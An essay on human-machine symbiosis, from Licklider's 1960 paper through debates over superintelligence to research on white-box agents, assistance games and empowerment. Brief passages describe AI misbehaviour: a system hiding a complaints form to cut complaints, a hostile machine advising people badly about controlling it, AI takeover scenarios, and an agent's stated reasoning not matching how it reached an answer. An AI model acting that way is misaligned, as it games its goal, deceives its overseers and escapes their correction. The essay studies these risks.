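# Human-machine symbiosis, and whether it is a problem that research can solve

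## What "human-machine symbiosis" means and where the idea comes from

Human-machine symbiosis is an arrangement in which people and machines both benefit from living or working closely together. The word "symbiosis" comes from biology, where it means a close and lasting association between two different kinds of organism. In 1960 a psychologist used it to describe a person and a computer thinking together. Researchers have since also applied the phrase to the aims of physically connecting brains to computers and living long-term alongside machines more capable than people.

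### Licklider's paper

J. C. R. Licklider was a psychologist who had trained in the study of hearing and worked at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) argued that people and computers would soon think together far better than people think alone. Some sources wrongly date the paper to 1962. According to a note in the printed original, the journal received the manuscript on 13 January 1960, for its March issue, and the US Air Force had paid for most of the background work.

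In 1960, Licklider explained symbiosis using the example of the fig tree, which only one kind of wasp pollinates. The wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree cannot reproduce without the wasp and the wasp cannot eat without the tree. He used a dictionary's definition of symbiosis as two "dissimilar organisms" living in intimate association or even close union. He wrote that there were many man-machine systems at the time, but no man-computer symbioses.

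The human-machine systems of Licklider's day lacked a second real member. A crane or a telescope extends what a person's arm or eye can do, but the person still supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success. Licklider called this "mechanically extended man", a term he borrowed from J. D. North, and remarked that such a system contains only one organism. At the other extreme is automation, in which a machine does the whole task without a person. Licklider thought that many large computer-centred control systems at the time were failed attempts at automation. Their operators mostly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate, so they were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

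Licklider wanted computers to do two things they could not yet do. The first was to help a person work out what the question was, by revealing flaws in the reasoning. Computers in 1960 solved problems that somebody had already fully formulated, and the whole process stopped if an alternative came up that the programmer had not foreseen. The second was to keep up with events. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets 47 seconds of calculation and a 20-foot sheet of numbers, long after the battle is over.

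His evidence that this would help came from a study of his own working day. In the spring and summer of 1957 Licklider tried to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them. In one case he had to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable. He then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also admitted that he had chosen which problems to take on more by whether the clerical work was feasible than by whether he was intellectually capable of solving them.

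Licklider's only subject was himself. He called the sampling inadequate, hoped his case was not typical, and gave up on a detailed log because keeping records had become the main thing he did. The figure of 85 per cent is therefore best treated as anecdotal. A bigger difficulty is that such a figure may not fall as machines improve. Foster (2007), in *Human-Machine Symbiosis, 50 Years On*, pointed out that a computer could by then process the six speech datasets in seconds, but that researchers' mechanical work had not obviously shrunk. A biologist with a DNA microarray could make tens of thousands of measurements in the time one used to take, but still had to set up the experiments, store the data and analyse the results. Foster did not run a time study, and he described his own material as not rigorous. If he was right, the share of the day spent on routine work is a poor measure of progress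 towards symbiosis, because new routine work appears as fast as machines remove the old.

Licklider's proposed division of labour follows from the diary. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations, which he thought were collectively too numerous to neglect. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. But people were also to fill in wherever the computer had no applicable routine, which is close to what the operators of the failed automatic systems he described did all day. The difference between a symbiosis and a half-finished automation therefore has to depend on who sets the goal and who judges the outcome, not on the tasks alone.

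None of the necessary equipment existed, and much of the paper concerns what engineers would have to build. Licklider named five gaps:

- A large computer was too fast and too costly to wait on one person's thoughts, so many users would have to share it. He pictured "thinking centers" within 10 or 15 years, part library and part computer, with communication lines between them.
- Memory was too small and too dear. To store any appreciable part of a technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars. He expected books to stay in use.
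- Computers had to find things in memory by name and by pattern, and much faster than by searching item after item. He liked Edward Fredkin's "trie", which stores an entry character by character along a branching path, so that entries with the same opening letters share the same space.
- People and computers had no suitable common language. People give one another goals, and a traveller from Boston to Los Angeles does not start with every turn written down. Programmers had to give computers the exact steps. Licklider thought the dissimilarity of the two kinds of language might be the most serious obstacle of all.
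- Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter for quick exchange with a person. He wanted a surface on which both could draw and write, large wall displays for teams, and speech recognition with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, which some organisations would happily have attempted in five years.

This is a workable research agenda, and Licklider soon had public money to spend on part of it as the first director of a US government computing office founded in 1962. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) recounts that he emphasised time-sharing there. In 2007, Foster wrote that many of the advances Licklider envisioned had arrived. But Licklider never specified what observation would show that symbiosis itself had arrived, and not just the equipment for it.

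Licklider expected symbiosis to be an interim stage. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar mistakes, and Licklider was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines by themselves would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in the intellectual history of mankind. He said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but did not discuss what they would do afterwards.

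### Engelbart's framework

Two years later, Douglas Engelbart of the research institute SRI published *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He credited Licklider with the expression "man-computer symbiosis", but his own aim was to improve a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He argued that people already do this with four kinds of help: artifacts, language, methodology and training. He called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained, and he wanted engineers to redesign it as a whole because a change in one part affects the rest. For example, a writer whose typewriter could copy and rearrange old text would draft differently, then keep different files, then take on more complicated trains of thought. His main illustration was an architect at a three-foot screen. The architect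 enters walls and floors, and a computer "clerk" works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" for this, but held that the extra intelligence belongs to the whole system and that the person's native intelligence does not increase.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, treats Licklider and Engelbart as founders of rival schools, with Licklider wanting a teammate and Engelbart a tool. Licklider did compare the computer to a colleague, which partly supports this reading. But Tong also calls Licklider's partnership "co-equal", which overstates the computer's role. Licklider expected people to lead and evaluate, and the computer to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant. Stefik (2024), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative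 AIs*, instead separates computers that serve as infrastructure for human problem-solving from AI systems that join the team, and places Licklider's work in the first group.

Licklider and Engelbart both compared a person using a computer with a person working alone. Licklider hoped the partnership would outdo both the human brain and the computers of 1960, but the claim he based on his preliminary analyses was only that it would outperform an unaided person. This comparison tests for human augmentation, in which a person does better with a system than without it. Synergy is a stricter standard, requiring the two together to do better than either does alone. The difference hardly mattered when computers could do little without constant direction.

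### What biologists mean by the word

In biology, a symbiosis need not be beneficial, though the word sounds positive in everyday use. The German mycologist Anton de Bary defined it in the late 1870s as the living together of unlike organisms, with no mention of benefit. Biologists then argued for some 130 years over whether to reserve the word for partnerships that help both sides. According to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, the broad meaning is now standard in textbooks. The dictionary definition that Licklider quoted is also broad, and his fig tree example introduced the idea that both parties gain.

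Biologists classify symbioses by how they affect each partner's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* gives the usual three kinds: mutualism, in which both partners gain; commensalism, in which one gains and the other is unaffected; and parasitism, in which one gains and the other is harmed. *A Developing Symbiosis* describes a continuum along which a relationship can shift as its environment changes.

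Dependence is separate from benefit. Biologists call a symbiosis obligate for a partner that cannot survive without it, and facultative, or optional, for a partner that can. A shopkeeper who uses a calculator but can still add up on paper has a facultative relation to the calculator. A hospital that cannot admit patients when its computers are down has a close to obligate one, regardless of how much the computers help on an ordinary day.

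Figs and their wasps are a textbook case of obligate mutualism, but their partnership, though ancient and beneficial to both, involves more conflict than Licklider suggested. In the kind of fig species that *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism* describes, the wasp lays its eggs in structures that would otherwise become seeds, so the tree loses one seed for each egg. The tree needs some wasps to carry its pollen, but too many would leave it without offspring. *Metatranscriptome Analysis of Fig Flowers Provides Insights into Potential Mechanisms* contrasts pollinators with microbes that pass from parent to offspring inside their host, and so succeed or fail with it. Plants and pollinators have no such tie, so their interests overlap less, and the exchange can shift towards parasitism.

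The analogy is imperfect because a computer has no offspring and no fitness, and Licklider named nothing that it would gain. Strictly speaking, a useful machine with nothing at stake is at best a partner in a commensal relation. People who write about machines still tend to use "symbiosis" to mean mutualism, and the word has that sense below unless stated otherwise. What would count as a benefit to the machine is an open question.

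### Three uses of the phrase

Licklider used "symbiosis" to mean joint work between people and computers. For example, a lawyer and a language model might draft a contract together. The model proposes clauses, and the lawyer decides what the client needs and strikes out what is wrong. Both contribute to the contract, and neither depends on the other once it is finished.

Other people mean a physical connection through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. With electrodes in the brain, a paralysed person can move a cursor on a screen by trying to move a hand. Licklider asked for displays, writing surfaces and speech recognisers, all outside the skull, although his hope that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly" can sound like a forecast of brain-computer interfaces.

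A third group uses the term to mean coexistence with superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly all intellectual work. In one such future, these systems might design a country's medicines, run its power grid and advise its government, while the inhabitants live well and can still change course if they dislike where things are going. People might contribute very little to the work, but the relationship would count as symbiosis because it remained good for them, and perhaps for the machines. Licklider did not discuss this period, which would come after his interim.

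Progress on one of these aims need not advance the others. The lawyer has no use for an implant, which would not improve anyone's legal judgement. We could also build excellent drafting software and still not know how people would fare among machines that could work without their help.

All three aims raise the problem of alignment, which is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend or value. Licklider's remark about language shows why this task arises. A computer that follows a list of steps goes wrong mainly where the list is wrong, but a computer given a goal chooses its own steps and may choose some that nobody wanted. For example, a computer told to reduce the number of customer complaints might hide the complaints form. A person who notices can put the form back, but a superintelligence could find methods that people neither foresee nor know how to block. Alignment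 is narrower than symbiosis because it concerns what the machine pursues, whereas symbiosis concerns how both parties fare over time. A system could do exactly what its users ask for twenty years and still leave them unable to manage without it.

### Four tests of tractability

From here on, an aim is called tractable if people can state it precisely, measure it, split it into workable parts and assign it to an existing organization to carry out. The four tests below are this report's own. An aim can fail all four and still matter a great deal.

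1. Can two researchers agree whether the aim has been met? Show both of them the same people, the same machines and the same records. If one sees a symbiosis and the other sees a person with a good tool, and no further observation would settle it, the aim needs a better definition before it needs a laboratory.
2. Can anyone measure it now? The measure has to work with data that people can collect today. Licklider's share of hours lost to routine meets this condition, since anyone can keep a diary, though Foster's microarrays are a reason to doubt that it tracks the right thing.
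3. Does it split into parts? Separate teams should be able to work on the pieces, and finishing the pieces should add up to the aim. Licklider's five gaps divide up neatly. Whether closing them adds up to symbiosis is much less clear.
4. Can some body act on it? There has to be a laboratory, a funder, a regulator or a standards organisation with the authority and the money to take the next step. An aim that only humanity as a whole could carry out does not pass, because humanity as a whole has no budget and no staff.

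## The claim that this is humanity's last big problem

Nobody seems to have explicitly claimed in print that human-machine symbiosis is humanity's last big problem. The closest published remarks are I. J. Good's about the last invention and Nick Bostrom's about the last challenge.

### The last invention and the last challenge

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him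 sometimes omit this condition.

The condition is strange because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. People could trust the explanation only if the machine were already docile, since a hostile machine would have reason to advise them badly. Some of the work on control therefore has to come before the machine can help with it. In Good's earlier writing, this work consisted of choosing the machine's purpose. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Good thought this might end in Utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

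Good was much less sure of the outcome than the famous sentence suggests. Another writer had put the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". He expected the machines to create social problems but thought they might also solve them, along with those made by "microbes and men". Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes a passage in which Good says it is more probable than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

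When the Oxford philosopher Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted him on the prospect of machines that surpass human intelligence. Whether people succeed or fail at this challenge, he said, "it is probably the last challenge we will ever face". If they fail, it would be the last because they would be dead or no longer in charge, and if they succeed, because they would have machines to deal with whatever comes next.

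Neither man was writing about symbiosis, though Good used the word for the period before the ultraintelligent machine, when people and machines working in very close cooperation might do the best intellectual work. He preferred the term "biomechanical". His example was a chess player who supplies the imagination while a computer supplies fast and accurate calculation. Licklider also regarded symbiosis as an interim stage. So anyone who calls symbiosis the last problem must mean the third use described earlier, coexistence with machines more capable than people.

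### The argument in premises

The case for the thesis can be put like this:

1. Capable machines will solve, or help solve, humanity's other problems.
2. Whether people benefit from this depends on the relation between people and machines.
3. So that relation is the last problem that people must solve themselves.

"Last" could mean last in time. But people would have to settle the relation between humans and machines before the machines became too strong to correct, and so before machines had solved most of the other problems, which makes it an early problem. "Last" could also mean most important, because if every other benefit depends on the relation, getting it wrong forfeits them all. A nuclear war that killed everyone would forfeit them too, though, so this problem isn't unique in that respect. The third possible meaning is the last problem that needs people, because machines would handle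 any new ones. This version is the easiest to defend and the one the argument is meant to support.

The first premise also shifts from "solve" to "help solve". If machines only help doctors find a cure for a disease, the doctors still have a cure to find, and the relation with machines is not the last problem left. The conclusion follows only if machines can solve the other problems on their own.

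### Will machines solve the other problems?

AI systems have begun to solve open problems in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (2026) published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a check could contain errors. Still, a correct proof of an open question is a complete solution that doesn't need to be manufactured or tested in a clinical trial.

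Software is different because someone has to release it and users have to want it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). These figures fit two explanations. The people who test and approve code may have been unable to keep up, and better machines might eventually do that work too. Or users may not have wanted much more software, in which case writing it faster solves very little.

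Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives a general reason to expect this sort of gap. Writing against the last-invention thesis in the *Taipei Times* (2026), he compared discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had excellent engines, but it broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, a machine might find a promising drug in an afternoon, but the drug helps nobody until it has passed trials and a factory can make it in bulk. Frey argues that when machines take over the early stages of discovery, people move to the remaining bottlenecks.

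Frey added that much practical knowledge is not written down. Foreign delegations travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn his methods from a blueprint. Frey also set a stricter test for replacing people, under which a machine would have to outperform people using that same machine. His example was Go. Seven years after a program beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions.

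The best reply is that bottlenecks are problems too, so the first premise covers them. A robot on the factory floor could learn unwritten routines as an apprentice does. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI systems to design robots and manage the human workers who build the first of them, until human labour no longer limits industry. The Go result concerned particular programs and does not show that every later system will have a weakness people can find.

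Frey has shown that today's machines leave a lot of work for people, but not that all future machines will. Still, the thesis requires machines that can do everything, including the trials, the factories and the permissions, and neither the manuscripts nor the coding figures come close to establishing that. The first premise is a forecast unless "solve" is weakened to "help solve", which the evidence supports well.

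### Does the benefit depend on the relation?

It does, but it also depends on relations among people. Suppose a dictator has an army of drones that follows every order perfectly. The relationship between the dictator and the drones works extremely well, but everyone else is worse off than before, because a dictator with human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire. This is one of the routes to extreme concentration of power that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

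*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that the fundamental issue is how much power a superintelligent system confers, whether on its user or on itself. Even an entirely obedient system could do enormous damage in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to acquire weapons to kill nearly everyone. Nielsen also argues that joining brains to computers, which some people propose as a protection, might help against a rogue machine but might also create new opportunities for misuse.

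People who hold the thesis could answer that "the relation between people and machines" means the relation with all people, so a machine that serves one tyrant would not settle it. That is a fair reading, and it makes the second premise much more plausible, but it also makes the problem much larger. Settling the relation now includes deciding who controls the machines and how to stop those who do from abusing that control, which is a good part of politics. As people include more problems in "the relation", it becomes easier to call it the last one, but the claim becomes less useful for deciding what to work on.

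### Is it the only problem left for people?

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper against what they call the "all or nothing" view: either people fail to align AI and lose control permanently, or they succeed and use it to solve everything else. They argue that an intelligence explosion could bring a century of technological progress in about a decade, and that this would raise many "grand challenges", which they group under ten headings:

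- AI takeover, in which systems with goals of their own disempower people.
- Highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens or swarms of insect-sized drones.
- Concentration of power in one country, one company or even one person.
- Value lock-in. A regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and restore it whenever it liked.
- AI agents and digital minds. Somebody has to decide who is liable when an agent does harm, and whether software that might be conscious has rights.
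- Space governance, since the first country to exploit resources beyond Earth could come to dominate the others without fighting them.
- New competitive pressures that reward whoever is most willing to cut corners on safety.
- Epistemic disruption, meaning damage to people's ability to reason together. Very persuasive AI might spread falsehoods, or make people too suspicious to accept good arguments.
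- Abundance, where the challenge is to capture the gains and share them.
- Unknown unknowns.

The research-funding programme AI2050 likewise works from a list of hard problems, not from one.

A long list of grand challenges does not by itself refute the thesis, partly because the threshold for inclusion is low. A development counts as a grand challenge if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. Machine takeover might therefore matter hundreds of times more than another challenge on the list. Someone who believes the thesis can also reply that aligned superintelligence will deal with the other challenges when they arise.

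MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reply for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value. They think nanotechnology can mostly wait as well. But they object that other problems will arrive, or become much harder, before AI can help solve them. For example, a group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country. Nobody could then use a later, wiser AI to restore the balance of power, because that group would control it. They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is easier with willing human helpers who already hold some power.

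Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share. The expected share is the same either way, but the guarantee appeals to a country that values the first fifth of the world's resources more than the last fifth, as most would. Once one side has won, it has little reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

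Faster technological change makes all of this worse, because people do not speed up with it. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in it, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

The physicist David Deutsch objects for a different reason: he argues that solutions bring new problems, so there is no last one. Nielsen similarly calls how civilisation develops alongside science and technology the central problem of this century, but describes it as a recurring challenge that also includes climate change and genetic engineering. He quotes John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "for progress there is no cure" and that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Von Neumann expected safety to come from a long series of small, correct decisions.

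This refutes "last in time". It is a much weaker objection to "the last that needs people", because machines could keep solving the new problems as they arose. The exception, which is awkward for the thesis, is the relation with machines itself. It would keep producing new problems as the machines changed, and an arrangement that worked for one generation of systems might fail for the next. People would have to keep working on it unless they were willing to let the machines revise the terms.

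Conflicts among people are even harder to hand over to machines. Suppose two countries claim the same island, and each has a brilliant and perfectly loyal AI adviser. The countries would still disagree about the island. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI delegates that negotiate with full knowledge of both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. These delegates would rescue deals that fail today because neither side dares to reveal what it would accept. But they would not produce a deal if there is none that both sides prefer to fighting. Even when there is one, both countries have to accept it. Their agreement is part of what makes a peace, so smarter machines cannot fully replace it.

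The thesis is therefore too strong, but a weaker claim holds up. Before people rely on machines they cannot overrule, they have to make sure those machines serve them, and they cannot leave this entirely to the machines. If they get it wrong, they may lose the benefit of every other solution, which makes this one of the most urgent problems. Another is stopping a small group from using obedient machines to seize power, and it may have to be solved sooner.

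## The view that it is an engineering problem of people and machines working together

Some researchers still use "symbiosis" in Licklider's sense. They think people and machines work together badly because engineers have mostly built the machines to work alone. In their view, symbiosis needs better engineering, and the work can start now. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), by Gabriel Unger and Arvind Narayanan, proposes a research agenda for it. Unger is an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Narayanan leads a team at Princeton that evaluates AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

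Unger and Narayanan argue against the belief that AI has an inner logic that leads to automation. They think AI, like other technologies, can develop in several directions, and that researchers could choose to make teams of people and machines more capable. They accept that automation is sometimes good and that people sometimes oppose it for selfish reasons, but they think too much research goes into replacing people and too little into helping them. They blame this partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science.

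A company might sell a machine that does a whole job and expect people to step in when it fails. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* explains that this tends to go badly because a tool that fails to automate a task also makes a bad collaborator. The promise of automation was that the user would no longer need the expertise. If a program filled in tax returns, showed only the amount owed and was wrong one time in twenty, an accountant would have to redo every return to find the bad ones. If it also showed which receipt each figure came from, she could check only the doubtful figures.

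The agenda, which Unger and Narayanan call tentative, includes making an agent's work visible, making its replies faster and letting people steer it throughout.

### Steps that people can see and change

Developers usually judge an AI system by its final output. Users rarely see the steps that led to it, and may not understand them if they do, because a machine can work very differently from a person. Unger and Narayanan call this a black box. They want "white box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and drafts, so that a person could intervene at any of these points.

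The main thing missing is data about how people work. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, but no sketches or revisions, might produce a new painting in the same style, yet it could not talk anyone through how to make it. Software is the major exception, because programmers have published enormous archives of code that record each change. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable records.

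Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to write finished programs directly in machine instructions that nobody can comfortably read. They think programmers would feel replaced by such agents, even if the programs ran well. They suggest that other professions are heading for something similar unless somebody collects the missing records.

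Companies are already collecting records of how people work. Unger and Narayanan name Mercor, whose whole business is gathering such data, and Meta, which they accuse of studying its own employees in order to replace them. This is awkward for Unger and Narayanan's agenda, because a record of how a lawyer revises a contract can train either a system that shows her its revisions or one that replaces her. More data is therefore a poor sign of progress towards collaboration.

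A better sign would be that people catch and fix more mistakes. Researchers could plant an error early in a task, then compare lawyers who see the agent's steps with lawyers who see only the finished contract. They should also check that the agent applies a correction throughout the rest of the document. Finally, they should change a displayed step to see if the result changes, because the agent's tidy account of its reasoning could have little to do with how it reached the answer.

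Even honest, readable steps help only a person who can judge them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that guidelines and on-screen messages constantly tell users to audit, review and double-check, while the tools for doing so are "virtually absent". They add that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that checking requires. They want developers to give the needs of the person overseeing an agent as much weight as the agent's capability.

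### Replies fast enough for live work

Unger and Narayanan explain why delay matters by pointing out that a conversation breaks down if one person leaves the room for 20 minutes every time the other asks a question. Users can currently choose between a chatbot, which answers quickly but superficially, and an agent, which does thorough work but interrupts their train of thought. Licklider's imaginary commander waited a week for his calculation. Time-sharing removed most of that wait, but agents have reintroduced a shorter one.

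The delay can come from running a large model many times, searching for documents, opening a browser and waiting for other programs, so engineers would have to speed up several of these at once. Unger and Narayanan hope that faster agents would restore what psychologists call flow, the absorbed state in which a climber or chess player loses track of time. Flow depends on clear and immediate feedback. They report that many programmers have lost flow since they began supervising coding agents, and complain of overload and burnout. They describe the idea that better agents could give people more flow than they had before as a hypothesis.

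Speed is the easiest item on the agenda to measure. A team could hold the quality of the work constant, record how long the user waits, and try to reduce that time. It would also have to check that users stay on the task, since a 30-second wait is long enough for them to open their email.

Commercial progress may not solve this problem without a special programme, even though everyone likes a faster model. Developers can use extra speed to make the agent answer sooner or to have it do more in the same time. A customer who hands over a job at six in the evening and wants it finished by morning will prefer the second. If developers choose that, the person who wants to work alongside the agent will wait as long as before.

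### Steering without taking turns

Most people give an agent instructions, leave it to work, and come back to check the result. Unger and Narayanan object that many systems with a "human in the loop" still involve the person only at the start and the end. They want people to be able to steer the agent continually while it works, which coding agents already allow in a primitive form.

Other researchers had made similar complaints. In *AI as Collaborative Partner*, a paper from Engelbart's old institute SRI, Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025) describe human-AI teams in which people give orders, the two sides split the work superficially, and both have to speak in complete, unambiguous sentences. According to *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (2025), users must either set a rigid workflow in advance or watch the agents run. The paper objects that professionals often find out what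 the problem is by working on it. An architect may discover that a client dislikes open-plan kitchens only after drawing one, and by then the agent may have finished the plans for all three floors.

Adding more agents does not remove the difficulty. In *Genie Lessons*, the programmer Kent Beck argues that swarms of coding agents often leave the engineer to coordinate them, and that the real frontier is several people developing software together in real time with AI assistance. Beck presents this as a practitioner's judgement, but it agrees with what Unger and Narayanan report about overload.

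Continual steering is hard because corrections arrive when some of the work is already done. Suppose an agent is planning a conference for 200 people and, halfway through, the organiser learns that the budget has halved. The agent has to work out which decisions still stand, which it can reverse, and which it can't, such as the invitations it has already sent. Progress would mean that it responds quickly, keeps the work that is still good, and leaves the organiser able to take over. A FAR.AI talk, *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, proposes concrete evaluations of how well people supervise agents and raises the question of how easily people can take back control they have given away.

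The problem gets harder still when several people share one agent. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri et al., 2026) describes a persistent agent that several teams at a large technology company used, and that acted without waiting for requests. The agent disrupted unwritten rules about how colleagues work together, and people had to negotiate what sort of colleague it was and how far to trust it. The study was qualitative and covered a single company, so it doesn't show how common these problems are. But it suggests a limit to what engineering can solve. If one manager tells the agent to hurry and another tells it to stop, making it more responsive won't settle which of them has the authority.

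### Assistance games

An agent that accepts steering must still decide when to act on its best guess and when to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues modeled this decision mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now call their model an assistance game.

The game has two players, a person and an assistant. Both can see the state of the world, *s*, and what the other does. Only the person knows the goal, θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each goal the person might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches. Both players receive the same reward, *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴬ; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action *a*ᴴ, the assistant's action *a*ᴬ and the goal. Each tries to maximise the expected total reward over the whole game. The assistant has a reason to learn from the person because the reward depends on a goal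 it cannot see.

For example, a user tells an assistant, "Book me a flight to Portland". The assistant assigns a 60 per cent chance to Oregon and 40 per cent to Maine. Both of them gain 10 points from the right ticket, lose 10 from the wrong one, and lose 1 if the assistant asks a question, because it interrupts her.

- If the assistant books Oregon at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.
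- If it asks first and she answers correctly, it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points.

So the assistant should ask. In general, suppose its best guess is right with probability *p*, the right action gains *g*, the wrong one loses *l*, and asking first reduces the gain by *c*. Then asking is better whenever (1 − *p*)(*g* + *l*) > *c*. With these numbers, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 95 per cent sure of its guess.

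That calculation assumed a reliable answer. Suppose instead that the user is in a hurry and picks the wrong Portland one time in five. Asking is now worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 points, so the assistant should act without asking once it is 75 per cent sure. The mathematics alone may therefore not keep people in charge. An assistant that takes people to be careless or badly informed will consult them less, and if people lose skill by relying on it, its low estimate of them may become accurate.

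The model also needs a list of possible goals. If the user wants a train ticket and the list includes only flights, the assistant can ask which Portland she means and still get the booking wrong.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, because the assistant has to plan under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried a much larger one in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the person knows which of more than 10^400 possible buildings is the goal. Their system extends AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by simulating future moves, with a neural network that predicts the person's next actions and the reward. It did better than assistants trained by imitation and assistants trained by trial and error without planning ahead. When real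 people played with it, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

This is good evidence that the approach can work on a problem of some size. It also shows human augmentation, since people did better with the assistant than without it. The experiment doesn't test for synergy, because the assistant's main handicap was that nobody had told it the goal. The Minecraft players also knew what they wanted from the start, whereas the architect with the open-plan kitchen had to find out as she worked. A model in which θ stays fixed and the person always knows it leaves out that part of her work.

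### Empowerment

Another approach avoids guessing the goal altogether. The assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much that person's actions can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). For a person in state *s* it is

*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

where *A* is the person's action and *S*′ is the state that follows. The term *I* is the mutual information between them, meaning how much an observer who knows the action learns about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways in which the person might choose among the available actions.

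Suppose someone is in a room with four doors, each leading to a different place. If every door opens, her choice determines which of the four places she reaches, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If three are locked and she has to leave by the fourth, her empowerment is zero. It is also zero if all four doors open but a lift then takes her to a random floor, because her choice doesn't affect where she ends up. An assistant can raise her empowerment by unlocking doors without learning where she wants to go.

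Ellis, Myers, Tuyls and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Coding assistants usually suggest a long stretch of code and often make choices that the programmer wanted to make. Theirs, called Empower, learned from existing code, without human ratings, to write the predictable part and stop where the next step became hard to predict. They reasoned that this is where the programmer's decision matters. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred Empower to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. In a test with a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on hard coding questions by an average of 192 per cent over an assistant trained by imitation.

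Eighteen people is a small sample, and the largest figure comes from a simulated programmer. Still, I expect few people would object to an assistant that does the boring part and leaves the rest to them, and the experiment shows that developers can train an assistant directly to do this.

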